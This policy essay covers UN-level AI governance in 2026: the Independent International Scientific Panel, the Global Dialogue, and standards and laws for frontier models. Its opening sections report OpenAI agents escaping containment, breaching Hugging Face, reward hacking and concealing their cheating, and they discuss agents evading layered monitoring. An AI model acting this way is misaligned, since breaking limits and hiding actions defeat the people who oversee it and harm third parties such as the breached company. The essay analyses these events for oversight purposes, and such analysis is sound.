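The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI failed to notice it for days, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion (80,000 Hours, *'Warning shots' for AI*). Hugging Face said publicly that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models, Scientific American reported.

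The Panel published its first thematic brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. With only an annual report, governments would have had to wait until 2027. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when heads of state gather in New York.

### What the Panel concluded, and what it left open

Bengio summarised the finding in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to dependably steer, limit or halt an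 AI system that acts on its own.

The brief offers two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The other, which the Panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can give agents unintended goals, leading them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Part of the mechanism is reward hacking, in which an agent earns rewards during training by finding a way to raise its score without doing the task. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the scoring itself.

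Both explanations can be true. Saxe, an expert, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. Stronger barriers might well have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but weak barriers would not explain why the agents tried to hide their cheating. The concealment is therefore better evidence than the break-in for the more serious explanation.

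The Panel did not investigate the incident itself. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR had agreed only to review specific questions briefly, not to search fully for the root cause. The UN's most detailed work on frontier-model safety therefore still depends heavily on what a developer chose to disclose about its own failure.

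The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It also leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. It notes that stopping these particular agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

### The safety practices in the brief

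The brief reviews methods from other dangerous fields, including aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, but makes no recommendations. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, singled out incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards.

The case for international coordination is clearest for incident reporting. The Panel points out that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern. If developers reported incidents to a shared body, analysts might notice that agents from different companies were escaping tests in similar ways. The reports would need common definitions of an "incident" and its severity, and standards committees routinely write such definitions. Getting companies to file reports is harder and would probably require a law.

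Independent scrutiny would come from people who do not work for the developer. METR's limited review shows how much this scrutiny depends on the access reviewers get. Layered safeguards are separate barriers arranged so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. For example, an agent's test environment might have no route to the internet, while a second system monitors for attempts to find one and a person can shut everything down.

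Lu warned that these practices may not be enough. The Panel is worried about agents that conceal their actions, a problem that aircraft inspectors do not face. An agent that understood how its monitoring worked might get past several layers of it with a single trick. Lu wanted new "system-level assurance" covering both the AI and the system around it, which matches the Panel's earlier advice to test whole deployed systems.

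UN News reported that the Panel had "called" for safeguards to adapt, in a story republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). In its own summary, the Panel describes the practices only as possible options for decision-makers. But it also tells governments that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling", so it clearly cares how they respond.

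### Doubts about independence

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a week after the preliminary report came out, that the Panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or governments. Their criticism was not opposition to having a panel, since Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed it. The Panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, but does not disclose the amounts or conditions of their donations. It also does not publish its members' declarations of interest.

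The Panel has good safeguards against government interference. Its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to its FAQ, and the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Governments cannot remove sentences from its findings, as they can from the summaries of IPCC climate reports. The secretariat is less clearly independent. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to give the secretariat role to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, but that office now coordinates the secretariat.

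The safeguards against industry influence are less convincing. The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated and "on an ongoing basis", but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, and the brief on OpenAI's agents is unflattering to the company. But outsiders cannot judge how much the ties matter without seeing the disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database, and the Panel could do the same without a new resolution.

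Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the Panel warns against relying on developers' evidence and then relies on it. One example is the report's box on cyberattacks, which describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used software. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, from flyingpenguin, objects that the box's sources are two Anthropic pages and a blog post by Mozilla, a participant in Anthropic's project. Mozilla is arguably a good source, since it had to fix the flaws in its Firefox browser and could count them. But the Panel did not explain how it had weighed these sources, and it gave the rise in monthly security fixes as 1,000%, when its own figures, from 20 or 30 fixes to 423, imply considerably more.

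The critics also accused the Panel of smoothing over disagreement and of giving too much space to catastrophic risk. The first complaint is partly right, because the report represents a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point, and it does not identify who disagreed about what. On economics, though, the Panel does set out conflicting studies and widely different forecasts. By contrast, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the experts for reaching so much agreement so quickly.

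The complaint about catastrophic risk seems overstated. Only two of the eight headings in the Panel's main evidence deal chiefly with testing and controlling advanced systems. Most of the others concern inequality, development, misinformation and human rights. The Panel has also listed the environment, child safety and governance instruments as possible subjects for later briefs. However, it chose loss of control for its first brief and has not published how it ranks its topics.

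Oweke argued in June 2026 that scientists lose credibility when governments interfere with them, but that governments ignore scientists who take no interest in government concerns. The IPCC has elaborate rules for managing this tension, while the AI panel had to write its own from scratch. Oweke thought the panel's choices before its first annual report would decide whether governments trusted it. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its rules and records of its deliberations, set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pool its funding so that no government's donation is tied to a particular output.

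### The Panel's definition of AI

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objected to how the Panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023, but the EU's AI Act still describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel instead describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that this definition leaves out people, including the companies that choose the data, the training methods and when to release a system.

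Some of the Panel's sentences read as if AI systems develop their behavior on their own. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering and agreeing with users, although companies trained and released those chatbots. A regulator who thinks chatbots picked up flattery by themselves may overlook the people who could have prevented it.

Elsewhere in its report, the Panel is clear about who is responsible. It describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and says private firms decide on safeguards and release. Salvaggio acknowledges one such passage, which identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, but finds it inconsistent with the rest of the report.

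His argument is less persuasive on deception. He argues that models do not learn to lie, and that developers prompt them in ways that allow lying. In the OpenAI incident, people designed the training and built the faulty test environment, but nobody chose the agents' individual steps or, as far as is known, wanted them to hide their cheating. A useful safety standard would have to cover both the developer's choices and behaviour the developer did not foresee.

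A government that adopted the Panel's definition would also add to the confusion over terms that the standards exchange was meant to reduce, because the EU's AI Act already follows the OECD's wording closely.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers many of the same topics. Thirty nations commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Bengio and 95 other experts published the first full edition in January 2025 and an update that October, and a second edition followed in 2026. The report deals with the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them, while the Panel must also cover subjects such as farming, schooling and economic growth. Someone designing tests for a frontier model will probably find the Safety Report more useful.

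The Panel's preliminary report relies heavily on the 2026 edition, which appears twice in its references. The Panel cites it for the evidence dilemma and for the finding that safety depends on developers' goodwill, so a government should not treat the two reports' agreement on these points as independent confirmation.

The Safety Report and the Panel differ in who has final authority over the text. The Safety Report's chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it, according to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT. On the Panel, Bengio shares the chair with Ressa and needs wording that 40 people can broadly accept. A single editor can state an uncomfortable conclusion more sharply, but a government that distrusts the editor can dismiss it more easily.

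The Panel's advantage is its standing with governments. The Assembly appointed its members, and its reports go to all 193 member states, many of which had no part in commissioning the Safety Report. A ministry in a country without a safety institute can cite the Panel's findings on testing to its parliament, or ask its national standards organisation to propose work on them. The Panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

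## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The scientific panel presents its annual reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. At the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, speakers proposed common terms, compatible incident reports and tests that several countries would accept, which is much the same work the Advisory Body had wanted a standards exchange to do. The co-chairs did not list any of these proposals among the points on which they saw agreement emerging.

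### What the resolution provides for

Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, participants in the Dialogue meet to discuss international cooperation on AI and to "share best practices and lessons learned". The resolution gives them no power to adopt rules, and neither the Dialogue nor the Panel covers military AI. All UN member states and observers can attend, along with UN agencies. Companies, universities and civil society groups need accreditation, and nobody may attend in a purely personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open", citing barriers to meaningful participation by civil society.

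The resolution lists seven subjects, which the organisers grouped into four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- bridging AI divides, which includes capacity-building and open-source models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which includes the interoperability of countries' approaches to governance
- human rights, which includes transparency, accountability and human oversight.

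Technical standards fall under interoperability rather than being one of the seven subjects themselves, so they share discussion time with laws and voluntary codes. The grouping also divides frontier-model safety between two themes, with model testing under the third and human oversight of models under the fourth.

Each session ends with a summary by two co-chairs, ambassadors appointed by the president of the General Assembly. A negotiated text would have needed every government's consent. Governments took five months to agree on the short resolution that created the Dialogue, so they could hardly have agreed on a statement on AI governance in two days. A summary can also include the views of companies and civil society groups, which have no vote in UN negotiations. But no government has accepted the summary, so a state that dislikes a sentence in it can say that the co-chairs wrote it.

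### What governments and others wanted to discuss

Governments launched the Dialogue at a high-level meeting in September 2025, and consultations ran for six months from January 2026. By June the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society and individuals, according to the United Nations (2026). The questionnaire, which appears in a submission by the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), listed the resolution's seven subjects and asked respondents to select up to four as priorities for urgent action.

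*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The paper gives the order without percentages, so the gap between the top two could be small. A government could also choose both subjects, and many may have.

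The ranking is weak evidence that people outside government wanted to talk about frontier models. The option on the form was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covers anything from a biased hiring program to a model that helps someone make a weapon. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and address harms that people in many countries, especially in the global South, already experience.

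Still, the governments' choice is understandable, since most UN members are developing countries that are short of computing power and trained people. Some of that capacity would also help with safety. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research studio, told the Geneva discussion on AI divides that the lack of oversight capacity was one of the least-discussed divides, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. A ministry that cannot evaluate a model or investigate an incident needs training before it can make much use of an international test standard.

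### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so at least 30 member states sent none. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the total at more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Some accounts give higher numbers, such as the over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries reported in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

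Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI. He proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue cannot take up military AI.

The Panel then had an hour to present its preliminary report. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, said the report gave participants a shared baseline of evidence, and speakers used it as one. In the safety discussion, for instance, the Costa Rican co-chair cited the Panel's figures on computing power and argued that the countries with the most of it also have more influence over which risks researchers measure.

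The civil society groups, academics and companies that met the co-chairs in Geneva on 8 July were less satisfied, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. Some thought the Panel had led with AI's opportunities and neglected bias and other risks that depend on local context, and some found its treatment of AI agents misleading. Participants welcomed the Panel's refusal to treat AI as inevitable.

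The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* left little room for detail. The four thematic discussions lasted two or three hours each and ran in pairs. The safety session, which covered testing AI systems, was held at the same time on the second morning as the human rights session, which covered human oversight of them, so a one-person delegation had to choose between the two.

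### The discussion on safety and interoperability

One government and one outside organisation co-chaired each thematic discussion. The co-chairs for safety were Costa Rica, represented by Paula Bogantes Zamora, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit represented by Rebecca Finlay. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Bogantes opened by saying that "the world does not need more AI principles" and that it needed a common way to prove that people were applying the existing ones.

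She proposed "minimal viable interoperability", a short list of things for countries to advance before the 2027 session:

- shared terms and comparable classes of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that other countries can use
- methods for evaluating AI in many languages.

Alongside these, countries would work towards mutual recognition, in which one country accepts a test, audit or certificate from another. Developers would then not have to repeat the same test in every market, and a country without a laboratory could rely on a foreign one. For frontier models, countries would first have to agree on a test worth recognising. The rest of the list is realistic over several years, but ten months is very short. Bogantes did not say who would write the shared terms.

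Finlay wanted stronger independent evidence on safety, more disclosure by companies, and a shared baseline of good practice that the public could use to measure progress. She argued that disclosure was not enough without benchmarks, standards and outside evaluators to interpret it. She recalled that Guterres had called the day before for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. His call was among the most direct references to frontier-model safety in Geneva. As head of the UN Secretariat, he can ask governments and companies for such baselines but cannot impose them.

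Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, suggested linking countries' regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it widely. Linked sandboxes would let regulators in several countries run joint trials and share the evidence. This would probably work well for an AI product with a defined purpose, such as a tool for reading medical scans. It seems harder to apply to a frontier model, which a regulator would have to examine for dangers that have little to do with its intended uses.

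Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company that has to follow AI rules in many countries, mentioned the joint standards database as one possible starting point for making those rules work together, but explained why a catalogue or a shared vocabulary would not be enough. Infosys had tried to build an AI model to match requirements across different laws and standards, and found it difficult. He said that "transparency" has much the same intent everywhere, but that in ISO's standards it means a model must be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act a company needs evidence such as system logs.

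Ahmed's account simplifies ISO's position, since the ISO/IEC vocabulary defines transparency in two ways and neither is quite the same as explainability. His main point still holds. Two documents can agree on a principle and still require different work, so somebody has to compare them control by control. The database has no field for individual requirements, so it would need a major redesign to support such a comparison.

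Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, gave a more encouraging example. Officials comparing the code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process with a framework from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations were finding far more in common than gaps, and social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps. Both speakers were probably right, because Iida was comparing voluntary frameworks and Ahmed was trying to match detailed requirements. Agreeing on a test for dangerous abilities in a frontier model would be closer to Ahmed's problem, since two governments can easily agree that developers should assess the risk of biological misuse and still accept very different tests.

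Ahmed and Iida were on a panel of five speakers who shared 25 minutes, and the moderator, Virginia Dignum, limited each answer to three minutes.

### What the co-chairs' summary says

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET), sets them out in full. The first is that AI holds promise for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks. The second is that divides in infrastructure, skills and computing power decide which countries benefit. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system. The fourth is that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone".

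The table compares these four areas with proposals that speakers made in Geneva.

| Subject | What speakers proposed | In the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Help with computing power, skills and oversight | Yes, with a call for sustained investment |
| Children's safety | A pledge, safety by default and independent testing | Yes, as something to consider throughout the AI life cycle |
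| Interoperability | Shared terms, risk classes and documentation | Only as a general aim of "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Technical standards | Building on existing ones, with detailed comparison of their requirements | No |
| Testing | Mutual recognition of tests and audits, and independent evaluation | No |
| Incident reporting | Reports that other countries can use | No |
| Frontier models | Common baselines and ways to verify them | No |

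The co-chairs were recording where they saw views converging, so governments did not necessarily reject the last four. Most delegations may have had no position on how to test a frontier model. But a government that wants to pursue the subject in New York cannot claim that the co-chairs found agreement on it in Geneva. The four areas where the co-chairs did see convergence are so general that almost nobody could object to them. Even so, the co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

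Five civil society coalitions had asked for much more in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which came out while the co-chairs were still writing their summary. They wanted the summary to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing AI, and they wanted standardised benchmarks to replace measures that vendors choose. They also asked the co-chairs to list uses of AI where a ban or moratorium was appropriate, including systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Such a list would have brought the summary close to a risk threshold for frontier models. The areas of convergence contain no such list, although they do reflect the coalitions' concern for human rights.

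Bad timing may also have contributed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the Dialogue closed, so delegates in Geneva discussed incident reporting without the year's clearest example of why it matters. The Panel's brief on the breach appeared two weeks after the co-chairs' summary, so governments can first discuss it at a Dialogue in May 2027.

### How participants judged the first session

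Before the meeting, Tammsaar said it should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported. He was referring to the conference where governments completed the UN Charter in 1945. Afterwards, he more modestly told the civil society meeting that the main achievement was creating a UN platform for exchange, and he hoped coalitions would form there to carry the work forward. He wanted the second session to be more substantial and practical.

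Tanner and colleagues summarised a closed discussion among experts on 23 July, in which several speakers were similarly optimistic. More than one saw the Geneva dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear, given the UN's coming change of leadership and the tension between the United States and China. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than write new frameworks.

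Many of the complaints were about who could speak. López acknowledged that indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Several civil society organisations said at the 8 July meeting that they had been given no chance to engage, and participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The five coalitions also found that governments and everyone else had few opportunities to talk directly. They asked the organisers to help speakers from poorer countries get visas and to announce changes to panels at least two weeks in advance.

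A more serious criticism concerns substance. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars who read the governments' statements found no shared view on human rights and very little on a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The common theme they found was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it, which they thought suited the UN and could produce commitments. If they are right, the Dialogue may be most useful for building capacity, which governments had put first in the consultation.

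Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) was doubtful even about access. The organisers had presented the Dialogue as a "dialogue of dialogues" that would connect existing initiatives, but Chatham House argued that this could not counter the technological imbalance between the two AI superpowers and other countries. Whatever forum they meet in, countries that depend on American or Chinese models have less influence over the standards for those models.

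Participants in the 8 July meeting had firmer ideas on safety. Some wanted governments to agree within a year on a minimum set of prohibitions, starting with AI-generated material that sexually exploits children. Some also wanted developers to be required to ensure "controllability by design", and thought that transparency could not replace it. Governments could begin work on both ideas without a new test, but they would need one for controllability before anyone could enforce it.

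Executives from frontier developers also had a separate forum that week, the AI for Good Global Commission, which ITU had just launched. Its roughly 44 members included Jack Clark of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and James Manyika of Google, who had co-chaired the Advisory Body. The commission first met on 8 July and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That aim is worthwhile, but it leaves out the questions about testing and release that these companies are best placed to answer.

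### The second session and the end of the mandate

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. In October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, as its co-chairs.

These co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because, besides running the meeting, they must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The resulting text will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation expects in September 2027. Because governments themselves would agree to the text, it would carry more weight than a co-chairs' summary. If it named incident reporting or the evaluation of frontier models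 as a priority, for example, standards bodies could cite it when they propose new work.

The drawback is that any government could hold out for weaker wording, as several did during the talks on the Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as the central tension of a universal process. Including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on more than the least ambitious governments will accept. The Center sees the months before the New York session as decisive, and it wants the co-chairs to use the Panel's reports to choose themes and guide the consultations. That would help safety, since the Panel's reports cover testing and control far more than governments' discussions have.

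The UN describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but governments have mandated only one more meeting. The Panel's members serve until February 2029. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, perhaps at the Compact review, the Panel won't be able to present its 2028 report at a Dialogue meeting. It could still brief the General Assembly.

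## The steps from a UN text to a frontier developer's decisions

Even if governments agree on a text about AI governance in New York in May 2027, no frontier developer will have to change anything because of it. Six things would normally have to happen before a UN discussion led a developer to test a model differently or delay its release:

1. Scientists agree on a finding about what AI models can do.
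2. Governments or standards bodies agree on a definition or a risk threshold.
3. Experts write a test or a requirement.
4. A legislature or a customer makes it a condition, in law or in a contract.
5. Someone outside the company gets enough access to the model to check compliance.
6. The developer faces a consequence if it fails.

UN bodies can contribute findings and definitions, and the ITU can write standards, but laws, access and consequences depend almost entirely on national governments, the European Union and the companies.

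### What UN bodies can do at each step

The table uses the example of a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon.

| Step | Example | UN body that can act | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Models now give amateurs substantial help | The Panel | It cannot run experiments or demand a developer's data |
| Definition or threshold | How much help is too much | The Dialogue can discuss one and the General Assembly can recommend one | Neither can make a state or company accept it |
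| Test or requirement | The tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring | ITU | It cannot direct ISO, IEC or IEEE to write one |
| Law or contract | The developer must run the test before release | UN agencies, when they buy AI themselves | They cannot legislate |
| Access | An outside laboratory tests the unreleased model | None | No UN body has a right to inspect a developer |
| Consequence | A fine, or a ban on release | None in practice | Only the Security Council can bind states |

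A finding has to be fairly specific before anyone can build a standard on it. The claim that "AI could help people make biological weapons" is too vague for a committee to measure. If researchers found that amateurs with a model completed twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as amateurs with only a search engine, the committee would have a task to test and a baseline for comparison. Somebody else has to run the trial, but the Panel can report the result and explain how far to trust it.

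Agreeing on a threshold is harder. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, a catastrophic risk is one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. A developer can't measure deaths before releasing a model, so it has to translate that limit into an ability, such as guiding an amateur through a particular procedure, and then into a test score. Governments that agree on the number of deaths could still set different limits on the score.

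ITU has the power to write a test, but most of its experts work on telecommunications, and its new project on AI agents mainly concerns identity and trust. Any standards body that published realistic tasks in a test for biological misuse might also help an attacker. If a few laboratories kept the tasks private instead, governments would have to agree on which laboratories to trust.

The UN has slightly more influence as a customer. A UN agency that buys an AI system can write a standard into the contract, like any other buyer. But frontier developers sell to far larger customers and are unlikely to redesign their testing for one UN contract.

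Many governments have no better access to AI systems than the UN does. UN News (2026), summarising the Panel's preliminary report, noted that countries often depend on technologies they cannot "build, inspect, audit or adapt". An international test is of little use to these countries unless another government or an independent laboratory can run it for them.

The Security Council held a meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026, and it could in theory impose sanctions over AI. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto its decisions.

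These steps don't have to happen in this order. California set its threshold without waiting for a UN finding, and a developer may change its practices after a public embarrassment, with no law or standard involved. A UN report could contribute directly to that kind of pressure.

### The rules that already apply

Several sets of rules already bear on frontier models, ranging from binding law to an optional questionnaire.

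| Rules | What a frontier developer does | Who sets the tests or levels | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Tests for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards | The developer | Damage to its reputation, unless a law also applies |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assesses severe risks and reports to the EU's AI Office | Mostly the developer, under the code | A fine, or limits on selling the model |
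| California's SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and reports critical incidents | Mostly the developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US order of June 2026 | May give the government access before release | The government decides which models it covers | Nothing |
| Network of government AI institutes | May let an institute test its models | The institutes | Nothing |
| G7 reporting framework | May publish answers to a questionnaire | The developer describes its own practices | Nothing |

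Company safety frameworks came first. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the safeguards the developer will add if a model reaches a certain level. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The summit belonged to the series that began at Bletchley Park and had no formal connection to the UN. The developer writes the framework and can revise it, even when a new model is about to exceed one of the levels.

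The EU has since made parts of this practice compulsory. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model presumably carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025, explains how to do this. Its safety chapter covers four risks in particular:

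- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

A developer that signs the code decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, and normally sends the AI Office a report on a model by the model's release. It also brings in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in another way.

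California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. They must also regularly send the state their assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. By default, they send a summary every three months, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Reporting on internal use is valuable because a developer usually runs its strongest model internally before the public can use it.

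SB 53 is also the rule with the clearest opening for international standards. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says developers' frameworks "must show alignment with national and international standards". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as examples of suitable standards. But according to the State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

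The US government asks for less under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. As Tanner and colleagues describe, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Officials decide in a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models". The order states that it does not create a system of licences or permits, and it does not directly mention testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while NIST, which has the most experience with standards, is only consulted.

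NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does test models before release, under separate voluntary agreements reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new access would feed into CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them. The United States therefore has an arrangement for access but no agreed test to use with it.

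CAISI also takes part in an international network of government AI institutes, which ten members formed in San Francisco in November 2024. Besides the United States, they include Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. In joint exercises, several institutes have tested the same model and compared results. This is close to what a standards committee would need, because it reveals small choices, such as how long a model may work on a task, that can change a score. The network is not a UN body, and most UN member states do not belong to it.

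The G7's reporting framework is the most modest of these arrangements. Developers that volunteer answer questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Officials updated the framework in May 2026 to include more sources of data, and its organisers have encouraged developers to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. G7 leaders did not mention the framework in the texts they adopted at their summit in June.

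None of these rules draws on a standard that the UN coordinated, and the main ones came too early to do so. The experts finished the EU code on 10 July 2025, the day before ITU launched the standards database and nearly seven weeks before the General Assembly created the Panel. Newsom signed SB 53 nine months before the Panel's first report, and Trump signed his order a month before it. A Californian framework can cite ISO/IEC 42001, which is an international standard, but ISO and IEC published it before the Advisory Body proposed a standards exchange.

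Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, earlier chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the EU code. So far, expertise has moved from the EU's work to the UN's rather than the other way round.

The UN could have more influence on later versions of the frameworks California requires, because developers have to revise them every year and could add a good new standard without a new law. Its influence through incident reporting would be more limited. California's emergency services office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own requirements, but an international definition of an incident would first have to be adopted in that federal standard.

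### ISO/IEC and European standards for general-purpose models

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has published several standards that a frontier developer can use, though it did not write them specifically for frontier models. Besides ISO/IEC 42001, the most relevant are:

- **ISO/IEC 23894**, from 2023, which gives guidance on risk management. An organisation identifies what could go wrong with an AI system, estimates how likely and how serious it is, decides what to do, and keeps the decision under review.
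- **ISO/IEC 42005**, from 2025, which gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society. The organisation documents intended uses, foreseeable misuse and who could be affected.
- **ISO/IEC 42006**, also from 2025, which sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

A developer could use the guidance on risk to organise its work on biological misuse. But because it is guidance, an auditor cannot fail a developer for departing from it, and the developer still chooses which test to use and what result is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates more reliable, but they will still cover a management system rather than a model.

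SC 42 has also been working on documents more relevant to frontier models, including an amendment to add generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, its standard on concepts and vocabulary, and a part on red teaming in the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or behave dangerously. A standard could specify how to choose the testers, what access they need, and how they should record their attempts. Two laboratories could then at least tell whether they had tried equally hard to break a model. The committee would find it much harder to specify how many successful attacks should prevent a release.

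The European standards have more legal force but mostly concern high-risk uses of AI. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised counted the approval of EN 18286, a quality management standard, among the summer's successes. That standard is for providers of high-risk systems, as are others that CEN and CENELEC have been drafting on risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity and robustness.

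They could still affect a frontier developer indirectly. To meet its own obligations, for example, a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's general-purpose model needs to know how the model performs and where it fails. It can ask for this information in its contract with the developer, which may then improve its documentation for every customer. The developer is less likely to look for abilities unrelated to hiring, such as breaking into computer networks.

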